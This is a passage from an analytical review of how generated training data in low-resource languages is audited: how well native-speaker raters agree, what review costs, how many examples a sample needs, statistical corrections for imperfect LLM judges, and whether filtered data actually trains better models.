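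The native speakers a project can recruit may also differ from the people who will use the model. The speakers in the InstructLR project were graduate students with a background in computer science, and all were fluent in French. The reviewers of the Bambara and Fulfulde drafts found the content easy to follow, partly because the generator had kept French technical terms. Someone who speaks only Bambara might not have understood the same drafts. Dialect also affected the reviews, as some of the disagreements among the Zarma speakers came from regional differences in vocabulary and sentence structure. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* recommends that researchers record who their raters are and which populations they represent, since a rater who doesn't know the dialect of a text may misjudge it.

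Raters also seem to agree less about the text that most needs an audit. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and model translations of medical text into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. The ratings are out of 5, and the agreement coefficients measure how closely the raters agreed.

| | Human translations | Model translations |
|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy, average rating | 4.53 | 4.18 |
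| Fluency, average rating | 4.33 | 3.86 |
| Agreement on medical accuracy | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Agreement on fluency | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Raters agreed less on the model's translations for both criteria. A project that measures its raters' reliability on clean, human-written text may therefore overestimate their reliability on generated data.

More detailed rubrics are harder for people to apply consistently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people's agreement on translation errors, particularly in low-resource languages, was well below an alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. For some languages and subjects, models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The paper warns against treating this as a reason to replace people with models. If two speakers can't agree on where the errors are, a model's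 agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it has found the errors. The paper recommends clearer guidelines, better annotator training and ways to reduce fatigue.

Most projects don't report enough for an outsider to know whether they have this problem. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) reviewed 21 safety resources in August 2026. They counted each language in a resource separately, which gave 7 entries for Hausa, 10 for Swahili and 8 for French. Only 6 of the 25 entries had a published figure for how well human annotators agreed in that language.

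| What people labelled | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and abuse in tweets | Hausa | 0.75 |
| Sentiment in tweets | Hausa | 0.66 |
| Hate and abuse in tweets | Swahili | 0.55 |
| Political hate speech in tweets | Swahili | 0.44, rising to 0.55 in later rounds |
| Safety of prompts and replies | French | 0.47 |
| Extreme speech, graded by severity | Swahili | 0.13 |

French did worse than either African language on this count, with one entry out of eight, so the lack of reporting is not confined to low-resource languages. Some projects report a single figure for all their languages, which can hide a bad result in one of them. Others report how well a model agreed with people rather than what people found in the data.

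In at least one case, there was a good reason not to have two people label every item. Reading hate speech for weeks is harmful, and a second labeller doubles the exposure. Onuoha and colleagues accept this, but point out that it affects languages with few annotators most, so their data gets checked the least.

The lowest figure, 0.13, comes from a careful project that hired local fact-checkers in Kenya to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which the project designed to compare countries and which may not match the distinctions Kenyan readers make. That seems plausible, and if it is right, hiring more readers would not help much. The figure is also weak evidence about Swahili in particular, because only about 8% of the passages were purely in Swahili.

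Most of the datasets in the review consist of tweets or translated test prompts, not generated training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) does contain generated text. Models wrote safety policies and conversations, which the team then translated into African languages. The team scored the translations automatically and set a minimum of 70, and one native speaker per language also checked 20 translated pairs. The Swahili policies averaged 93.3 and the Hausa policies 66.4, yet according to Onuoha and colleagues the Hausa policies stayed in the release. The UbuntuGuard team says it filtered out low-scoring translations, so the Hausa average may have been calculated before filtering. Either way, both languages got the same native-speaker check, although the Hausa policies plainly needed a more thorough one.

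Onuoha and colleagues face the same difficulty in their own review, where one person assessed each entry and the whole team checked only the doubtful ones.

### When the human version is wrong

The human translations and corrections that auditors compare with generated text may contain errors, though auditors often assume they are right. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) corrected a widely used test set that human translators had produced. People also miss errors when they check generated text. One of the Icelandic tests in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* was written by a language model, then verified and corrected by people. It was much better than the machine-translated science questions, but it still contained errors.

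Corrections can even make a text worse. *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, 2026) covers 4,335 pairs of machine translations and Wikipedia editors' revisions of them, in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. In three of the five languages, native speakers mostly preferred the machine translation, and the researchers found that some edits had made it less fluent. Wikipedia editors are not trained auditors and may have been changing the content as well as the language. Still, a project that pays people to correct its data should have someone else compare a few of the corrected examples with the originals, preferably without knowing which is which.

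A language model could help find human mistakes. In *Trust but check*, Belay and colleagues (2026) used one to review human translations in African languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* cites their work as an example of trusting judges too much, because other research has found such reviews unreliable unless the prompt includes worked examples. If the model only flags sentences for a second speaker to read, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, but if the speaker defers to the model, it can spoil good text. Had the Zarma reviewers accepted all the checker's corrections, they would have changed 1,978 drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

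## How much human review is needed, and what does it cost?

Developers pay native speakers to repair datasets and to measure how many bad examples they contain. Speakers repair a dataset by finding the bad examples and correcting or discarding them. For measurement, they read a sample, which the developer uses to estimate the number of bad examples in the whole dataset. Repairing a large dataset by hand can cost millions of dollars, while a useful measurement may cost a few hundred.

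### The price of reading an example

The price depends mostly on how much work each example takes.

| Project | What the readers do | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination study, five well-resourced languages | Mark false statements in a passage, using a reference article | about $3.05 |
| UPDESH | Score text in an Indian language on several criteria | $2.00 |
| InstructLR | Review and correct an instruction-response pair | $0.40 (assumed) |
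| Hate-speech study, German | Answer two yes-or-no questions about a short comment | $0.08 |

Chitale and colleagues paid $2 per example for review of UPDESH, a rate they describe as well above average. At that rate, reviewing all 9.5 million examples once would cost about $19 million. Their audit of 2,000 examples would have cost about $4,000 with one reviewer per example.

Keita and colleagues estimate that human review would cost $20,000 for all 50,000 pairs, or $2,400 for only the 6,000 that the automatic checker flags. Both estimates use a rate of $0.40 per pair from an earlier study; their own Zarma reviewers were volunteers. The checker actually flagged 7,098 Zarma drafts, which would cost about $2,840 to review and still leave most of the dataset without human review.

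The paper also estimates that Llama 3 8B, with errors in 95% of its raw drafts, could produce a high-quality dataset for the same $2,400, but that can't be right. At a 95% error rate, 47,500 of the 50,000 drafts would have errors. The pipeline sends every draft that it flags or corrects to a person, so if people see only 6,000, at least 41,500 faulty drafts go into the dataset unchanged.

Machine labels are far cheaper than human ones. ul Islam and colleagues spent about $77 per language to have GPT-4 write test passages and mark the errors it had inserted. Human labels for five languages cost them $4,581, or about $916 per language. The gap was wider in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), which collected labels for German TikTok comments about immigration. Human labels cost 8.3 cents per comment, and GPT-5.2's cost about a tenth of a cent. Classifiers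 trained on about 25,000 of GPT-5.2's labels also did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human ones.

Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to find that out, because they scored every classifier against human labels. GPT-5.2 classified 22% of the comments as hostile to immigrants, and Qwen3.5 classified 31% that way. Without human labels, a developer would have no way to choose between those figures, even though both models know German well.

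### When speakers are scarcer than money

If a reader takes two minutes per example, $0.40 per example works out to $12 an hour. At that pace, one full-time reader would need about 11 years to get through the roughly 680,000 examples UPDESH has in each language. If the five Zarma volunteers split the work evenly, each would need about eight weeks of full-time work to read all 50,000 drafts. Reading only the 7,098 flagged drafts would take each of them a little over a week, which is still a lot to ask of graduate students.

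Higher pay helps only if there are more qualified people to attract. ul Islam and colleagues offered $14 an hour on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and most of the people who passed the screening test left because the work was so demanding. They were recruiting for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which together have hundreds of millions of speakers. A project in Zarma may be able to reach only a handful of people who read and write the language comfortably, understand the instructions and have the time. The team also couldn't substitute cheap machine labels in Hausa and Amharic, because GPT-4 wrote both languages too badly.

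It therefore makes sense to measure review in hours of speakers' time as well as dollars, and to work out how few readings are needed to answer the question.

### How many examples to read

If speakers read $n$ randomly chosen examples and find that a share $\hat{p}$ of them is bad, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole dataset is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

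If speakers find 30 bad examples among 300, for instance, the estimate is 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share. To plan a review, a developer can turn the formula around. For a margin of $m$ and a share expected to be near $p$, the number of readings is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The table assumes that about 10% of the examples are bad.

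| Margin | Examples to read | Cost at $0.40 | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | $56 | $278 |
| ±3 points | 385 | $154 | $770 |
| ±2 points | 865 | $346 | $1,730 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | $1,383 | $6,916 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so a random sample of 385 examples estimates the error rate in a dataset of 9.5 million about as precisely as in one of 50,000. Greater precision costs more, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many readings.

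Each language needs its own sample, though. A developer who wants a margin of error of three points in each of UPDESH's 13 Indian languages needs about 385 readings per language. That is about 5,000 readings in total, which would cost about $10,000 at $2 each. Spreading 385 readings over all 13 languages would leave about 30 for each, which is too few to notice that one language is much worse than the rest.

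### When the sample contains no defects

The interval formula fails when speakers find nothing wrong, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If a share $p$ of the dataset is bad, the chance of drawing $n$ good examples in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

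because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 random examples contain no defects, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. To get below 0.1%, which might matter for dangerous instructions, speakers would have to read 3,000 examples without finding one.

A single defect is nearly as uninformative. The speakers who audited UPDESH flagged one of 500 examples (0.2%) as problematic. If those 500 had been a simple random sample, the 95% interval for the rate of problematic examples would run from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Among the 2.15 million examples that the model wrote directly in each language, that would be between about 100 and about 24,000 problematic examples.

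The same arithmetic shows what Keita and colleagues could have learned about the 42,902 unreviewed Zarma drafts. At the rate they paid, reviewing 300 of them would have cost $120. The three non-zero rows in the table below match the shares of faulty drafts that seemed possible, given the Bambara and Fulfulde reviews and the project's own assumption.

| Faulty drafts found in 300 | Estimated share | 95% interval | Faulty drafts among the 42,902 |
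|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | below 1% | fewer than about 430 |
| 18 | 6% | 3.3% to 8.7% | 1,400 to 3,700 |
| 27 | 9% | 5.8% to 12.2% | 2,500 to 5,300 |
| 63 | 21% | 16.4% to 25.6% | 7,000 to 11,000 |

The sample might not have been enough to tell whether the share was 6% or 9%, but it would easily have distinguished either from 21%. At two minutes per draft, ten hours would have been enough to read it.

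These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the reader notices every defect. If the reader notices only 80% of defects, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true rate below 1.25% rather than 1%. The sample also has to come from the text being checked. The Zarma checker raised no false alarms on 100 clean test sentences, which by the rule of three would put its false-alarm rate below 3%, but on real drafts the rate was at least 4.4%.

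### Reading both sides of the filter

It makes sense to start repairs with the drafts that a filter flags. About 72% of the flagged Zarma drafts had real errors, so at $0.40 per reading each error cost about 55 cents to find. If 9% of the accepted drafts were faulty, finding an error there would cost about $4.40.

Reading only the flagged drafts isn't enough to measure a judge's accuracy. The judge in the earlier example flags 120 of 1,000 drafts, 80 of them correctly. A speaker who reads all 120 learns that two-thirds of the flags are correct, but not how many bad drafts the judge missed among the other 880.

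| Bad drafts among the 880 accepted | Bad drafts in total | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 120 | 200 | 40% |
| 320 | 400 | 20% |

Finding out which row is true requires checking accepted drafts. If the speaker also reads 88 of them and finds 12 bad ones, the estimate is 120 misses and a sensitivity of 40%. The interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 30% to 58%, but it excludes both of the other rows.

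### Correcting a judge's flag rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can work back from its flag rate to the share of bad drafts, just as from its pass rate. With $b$, $s$ and $f$ again standing for the bad share, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{flag rate} = s\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

Solving for $b$, and writing specificity for $1-f$, gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

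Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a check flags 12% of drafts and has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%.

The correction that ul Islam and colleagues applied to their hallucination rates is riskier because it uses the share of flags that are correct, which depends on how common errors are in the test set. A test set with many planted errors can therefore make the estimate too high. If half the test drafts were bad, 89% of this judge's flags would be correct. In the real data, where 20% of drafts are bad, only 67% of the flags are correct, so using the 89% figure would give an estimate of 27%.

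The denominator in Rogan and Gladen's formula is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, such as a two-point error in the developer's estimate of the judge's specificity. The second judge in the table has a sensitivity of 0.90 and flags 22% of the same drafts.

| Specificity the developer uses | Estimate, weak judge (J = 0.35) | Estimate, better judge (J = 0.85) |
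|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.95 (correct) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.97 | 24.3% | 21.8% |

The specificity can easily be off by two points. When it is measured on 100 good drafts, its interval runs from about 91% to 99%, and that range alone moves the weak judge's estimate from 9% to 29%.

Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as $1/J^2$, so halving J quadruples the number of labels needed for the same precision. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, with a J of 0.84. At that level, a one-point error in the flag rate shifts the estimate by only 1.2 points. But Fiedler also found a J of 0.09, with an interval that included zero, when Mistral Large marked Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions in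 English. A one-point error then shifts the estimate by 11 points.

The formula can even return a negative defect rate, which happens when the judge flags fewer drafts than its supposed false-alarm rate alone would produce. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For films, its specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a set where people confirmed 23 defects, so no correction could recover the defect rate from its output.

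Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them reduces the work needed from speakers, but it works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on the new data. Mistral Large's J on the same biology questions was 0.38 for answers written by Qwen 2.5 7B, about four times its value for Gemma's answers. In one comparison of Qwen and Gemma, Fiedler found that reusing error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A developer who changes the generator, or moves from Hindi to Assamese, should expect to need new labels.

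### Adding a human correction to the judge's average

A newer method avoids the division. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) take the judge's average over the whole dataset and add the average difference between human and judge on a small random sample. If the judge gives example $i$ the score $f_i$, speakers give it $y_i$, the dataset has $N$ examples and the sample has $n$, the estimate is

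$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose a judge gives 50,000 Hitu answers an average of 3.5 out of 5, and speakers who rate a random sample of them score them 1.2 points lower on average than the judge did. The estimate for the whole dataset is 2.3. The judge's leniency does no harm, because the correction removes it. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

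where $\sigma_{f-y}$ is the spread of the differences between judge and speakers, and $\sigma_f$ the spread of the judge's scores. With a large dataset the second term almost vanishes. A judge that was always exactly one point too generous would have no spread in its differences, and a very small sample would do. A judge with the right average but a random order would be no use.

If the judge is bad enough, adding its scores makes the estimate worse than the speakers' ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight $\lambda$, which the method chooses from the data:

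$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With a well-chosen weight, the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone, although the weight is uncertain when there are very few labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. The difference is large when the judge is weak. These are the margins for the two judges above if speakers label 300 random drafts, 20% of which are bad, and the judge has scored far more.

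| Method | Weak judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±9.5 points | ±3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±4.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.1 points | ±2.6 points |

With the weak judge, using the 300 labels to correct the flag rate would give an interval twice as wide as ignoring the judge and counting the bad drafts among those 300. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes choosing the mix of good and bad examples in the labelled set to narrow the interval. In this example, the best mix would narrow it only from ±9.5 to about ±8.8. The correction therefore mainly makes sense when the judge is strong, or when new labels are impossible to get and there is good reason to trust old ones.

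### Where to send the readers

A developer can get most of the benefit from a simple method. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting by sorting the examples into groups by the judge's score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the human labels, weighted by group size. They tested this on collections that people had already labelled in full, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. With ten groups, adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests.

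In the example of 1,000 drafts, scaled up to a large dataset, the judge's scores make just two groups, flagged and accepted. Proportional sampling puts 36 of 300 readings in the flagged group and 264 in the accepted group. If two-thirds of the flagged drafts and 13.6% of the accepted ones are bad, the estimate is

$$0.12 \times 0.667 + 0.88 \times 0.136 = 0.20$$

and its margin is ±4.1 points, the same as for the best weight.

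Liu and colleagues also tested sending more readers to the groups where the judge's scores were less certain. This sometimes helped a good deal, but it made the estimate worse when people's opinions varied a lot within the groups that the judge scored confidently. A weak judge in a low-resource language is especially likely to give confident scores to fluent text with errors in it, so moving readers away from the accepted drafts is not worth the risk, even though those drafts get most of the readings. The gain would also be small in this example, since the ideal split would put 16% of the readings in the flagged group instead of 12%.

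### How much work a judge saves

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for the saving. With the best weight and plentiful judge scores,

$$\frac{\text{human labels needed with the judge}}{\text{human labels needed without it}} \approx 1 - \rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the speakers'. Squaring is harsh on weak judges. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, but a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

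The rule gives these savings when applied to the correlations that Arabov and Khaybullina measured in Bashkir and that Sinanta and colleagues measured in languages of Indonesia. The savings are approximate, partly because the rule assumes correlations computed from the scores themselves rather than from their ranks.

| Language and quality | Correlation | Saving | Ratings needed instead of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
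| Acehnese, fluency | 0.69 | 48% | 157 |
| Minangkabau, fluency | 0.47 | 22% | 234 |
| Bashkir, grammar | 0.46 | 21% | 237 |
| Indonesian, fluency | 0.37 | 14% | 259 |
| Bashkir, correctness of the language | 0.16 | under 3% | 292 |
| Hitu, fluency | 0.15 | 2% | 293 |

The rule seems to hold in practice. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) resampled six datasets to count how many labels different automatic scores saved, and the counts closely followed a theoretical saving ratio for prediction-powered comparisons. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a judge with a squared correlation below about 0.2 made 100 human labels worth fewer than 125. That paper's rule of thumb is a squared correlation of at least 0.4, and only Acehnese reaches it.

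So a judge tends to save the fewest human ratings in languages whose speakers are hardest to find. Hitu has very little text for a model to learn from, and a judge would save its speakers seven ratings out of 300. Acehnese and Indonesian don't fit this pattern, since Acehnese has far less text but its judge saves more ratings. The small saving for Indonesian matters less than it seems to, because nearly all the Indonesian texts got top marks, and a small sample is enough when ratings hardly vary.

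Measuring the correlation for a new language also takes human ratings, so a developer can't know it in advance. Even with 100 Bashkir texts, the grammar correlation could be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.60, so the judge could save between 8% and 36% of the readings. A project with only a few speakers should therefore plan for as many readings as it would need without the judge.

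## Does data that passes the checks train a better model?

Developers filter generated data because they expect the examples that a judge scores highly to teach a model the most. But the judge may be wrong about which examples are good, as it often is in Hitu or Igbo. A better judge would correct those scores, but even correctly scored examples may not be useful. If every sports story in a Hausa training set is a correctly labelled report of a football match, a model trained on it may not recognise a story about wrestling as sport, and a better judge wouldn't add the missing wrestling stories.

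### Five ways to choose 64 examples

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested the assumption in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, wrote examples for two tasks, sorting news stories by topic and labelling the sentiment of tweets. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the same year, judged whether each label was correct and how good the text was. For each of the eight task-language pairs, five methods each chose 64 examples from the same pool of up to 192. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each selection plus the same 64 real examples.

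One method took the first 64 examples. Another took the 64 with the best quality scores from the judge, and a third combined those scores with measures of complexity and diversity. The researchers designed the last two methods, which did not use the judge. Both used automatic tests to reject examples with flaws such as copying the test data or revealing the label through a superficial feature like length. One then chose at random from the remaining examples, and the other ranked them.

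The classifier's score is macro-F1, which measures accuracy on each label separately and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| How the method chose its 64 examples | Labels judged correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.767 | 0.167 |
| Judge's quality score | 0.890 | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 0.869 | 0.128 |
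| Automatic tests, then at random | 0.836 | 0.133 |
| Automatic tests, then ranking | 0.904 | 0.163 |

The method with the most labels judged correct produced a slightly worse classifier than no selection did. For each of the eight combinations of task and language, Ha Xuan and colleagues also ranked the five methods by judged correctness and by the classifier's score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.04. The correlation was 0.90 for Hausa tweets but negative in four combinations. Because each correlation rests on only five methods, the average could easily be 0.3 too high or too low.

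The table also has a result in favour of filtering, as the only method that relied entirely on the judge trained the best classifier. Its average lead over no selection was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.093, so the lead could be chance. The small deficit of the method with the cleanest labels could also be chance, with an interval from −0.079 to 0.078.

A bigger problem is that many of the classifiers had learned almost nothing. On the Swahili tweets, four of the five methods scored exactly 0.248. If a classifier gives every tweet the same one of three labels, and that label is right 59% of the time, its score is

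$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2 \times 0.59}{1 + 0.59} \approx 0.25$$

so these four had probably got stuck on one label. The score of a stuck classifier depends on how common its label is, which has little to do with the quality of the training data. Ha Xuan and colleagues count three of the eight combinations as collapsed, but there are signs of it elsewhere. On the Amharic tweets, four methods scored between 0.067 and 0.069.

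When the researchers leave out the three collapsed combinations, the correlation between the methods' average correctness and average score rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and the method with the cleanest labels slightly beats no selection. They say this strengthens their finding, because the judge's favourites still win by a wider margin. The higher correlation seems to weaken it, though five methods are too few to say much either way. They also used a single random seed, so they don't know how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

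No native speaker read the generated text, so it's unclear whether the judge made mistakes or the examples were correct but unhelpful for training. Ha Xuan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suspect that strict tests remove examples near the boundary between two labels, which a classifier needs in its training data. A lack of variety doesn't seem to be the reason, since the most varied set trained the worst classifier and the least varied set trained the best. Native speakers could show which explanation is right by labelling all the candidates, of which there are at most 1,536. This would cost about $600 at the $0.40 per reading that Keita and colleagues assumed. If the speakers' labels predicted the classifiers' scores and the judge's labels did not, the problem would be the judge's mistakes.

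The result may not carry over to alignment data. A garbled Yoruba sentence with the right label can still help train a classifier, which only has to predict the label. But a model in alignment training learns to reproduce the text, so it would learn to write garbled Yoruba.

### Half of a Hindi dataset

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter on real alignment data. Llama 3.1 405B translated about 200,000 instruction examples and 200,000 preference examples from English into Hindi, leaving code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. Google's translation service made a second version.

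A judge, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (2024), scored each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting. Only translations that scored 5 on all five criteria passed. Another round of scoring checked that each response still suited its request. The filters discarded half of the Llama translations and slightly more of the Google ones. The team then trained a small Hindi model on each version, filtered and unfiltered, together with English data.

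| Test of the trained model | Llama, unfiltered | Llama, filtered | Google, unfiltered | Google, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 44.3% | 43.4% | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| Following instructions | 57.1% | 55.5% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| Open questions, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.24 | 4.37 |
| Conversation, out of 10 | 4.51 | 4.97 | 5.01 | 4.62 |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.42 | 4.39 |

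Filtering slightly lowered the scores on maths and instruction-following, the two tests that don't need a judge. Results were mixed on the open questions and the conversations, which GPT-4o marked, and the conversation test had only 40 prompts. The models' fluency ratings didn't improve, even though they came from the same Nemotron judge that had chosen the data.

Paul and colleagues conclude that filtering makes training cheaper without losing much, which is fair. But the comparison doesn't show that the filter picks better examples, because the filtered dataset is also half the size. If $S$ is the score of the trained model, then

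$$S(\text{accepted half}) - S(\text{all}) = \bigl[S(\text{accepted half}) - S(\text{random half})\bigr] + \bigl[S(\text{random half}) - S(\text{all})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of choosing better examples, and the second is the loss from having fewer of them. The team measured only the total, which was close to zero. Perhaps the better examples made up for the smaller number, or neither quality nor quantity made much difference. In a separate experiment, adding more Hindi instruction data stopped helping after about 60,000 examples, so a random 100,000 might have done just as well.

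*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides the missing comparison between selected and random data, though not for a low-resource language. DeepSeek-V3 selected answers written by Llama 3 8B to train an older Llama model, which mostly performed better when trained on these selections than on random ones of the same size. A judge can evidently find useful examples when it is much stronger than the generator and handles the language well.

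Filtering probably also helps more when the raw data is worse. *ReMova* (2026) trained models to translate from English into Belarusian on existing collections of translated sentences. Cleaning the collections helped with nearly every kind of text. For conversations, training on the uncleaned data lowered Gemma 4's BLEU score from 32.5 to 31.6, while training on the cleaned data raised it to 34.7. *FineInstructions* (2026) generated instructions on a very large scale, and adding a judge changed little. With the smaller of two source collections, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 31.7% on one benchmark but fell from 20.2% to 19.2% on its harder version.

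None of these experiments measured safety. The team included unsafe examples, about 5% of the Hindi data, to teach the model to refuse, but none of the five tests measured whether it did.

### Do highly rated datasets make better teachers?

Developers also use judges to choose a generator. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, had ten models write training data in six languages and trained a separate copy of OLMo 3 7B on each dataset. They measured the data's diversity, length and perplexity, and had M-Prometheus, a 14-billion-parameter judge, rate its quality. Together, these measures explained 66% of the variation in the trained models' benchmark performance.

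The 66% figure pools all six languages, and some of it may reflect differences between them, since the German models did well whichever generator wrote their data and most of the Arabic ones did badly. A developer needs to choose among generators for one language, so the table gives the rank correlation within each language between the judge's rating of each dataset and the trained model's performance, calculated from the published averages. It leaves out Czech, where nearly all the trained models had the same score.

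| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Correlation, judge's rating and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.4% | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 5.2% | 0.54 |
| German | 6.0% | 0.53 |
| Indonesian | 0.95% | 0.04 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | −0.22 |

In Arabic, the dataset that the judge rated highest produced the worst model, and the one it rated second lowest produced the best. With only ten generators per language, the Spanish correlation is the only one that clearly differs from zero. Still, the judge's ratings were least useful in the two languages with the least web text, and both have far more web text than Zarma.

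### What the Zarma and UPDESH results compare

Keita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on their generated data and compared it with the same model trained on a machine-translated dataset. Both datasets started from the same French instructions. Two native speakers per language compared the models' answers to 500 prompts.

| Language | Preferred the InstructLR model | Preferred the machine-translation model | Tie |
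|---|---|---|---|
| Zarma | 78.4% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Bambara | 83.6% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Fulfulde | 80.8% | 11.0% | 8.2% |

This is strong evidence that the whole process beats machine translation with MADLAD-400, a 2023 model. It doesn't mean the answers were good. In Zarma, speakers gave the InstructLR model 2.9 out of 5 for correctness and the other model 2.1.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the filter. Besides the filtering, the two datasets differ in which model translated the instructions and how the responses were obtained. Keita and colleagues credit some of the gains to quality filtering, but they don't report training a model on the unfiltered drafts. The checker and the speakers found real errors in only about 10% of the Zarma drafts, so correcting those is unlikely to explain most of such a large advantage. The Bambara and Fulfulde datasets may have skipped the filter,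 and if so, unfiltered data beat machine translation by at least as much as the filtered Zarma data did.

Chitale and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on UPDESH and, separately, on three older datasets, Aya Collection, IndicAlign and Bactrian-X. The UPDESH version did best on 7 of 12 benchmarks for Llama and on 8 for Phi-4. Filtering can hardly explain this result, because the UPDESH filters removed only about 1% of the examples, and the datasets also differ in their generators, tasks and languages.

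In one informative ablation, the UPDESH team left out each half of the dataset in turn and trained models on the other half to see what each half contributed. The generation scores below use chrF, mostly on translation tests.

| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Both halves | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
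| Written directly in each language | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Translated from English | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |

Chitale and colleagues described the translated half's back-translation scores as consistently high, yet training Phi-4 on that half alone nearly destroyed its ability to do the generation tests. They take this as proof that writing data directly is better than translating it. But the halves also contain different tasks. The translated half is mostly reasoning problems, while the other half includes translation exercises, and the generation tests largely measure translation. Phi-4 may have done badly because maths problems, even when translated well, are the wrong preparation for a translation test.

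### When a model also marks the final test

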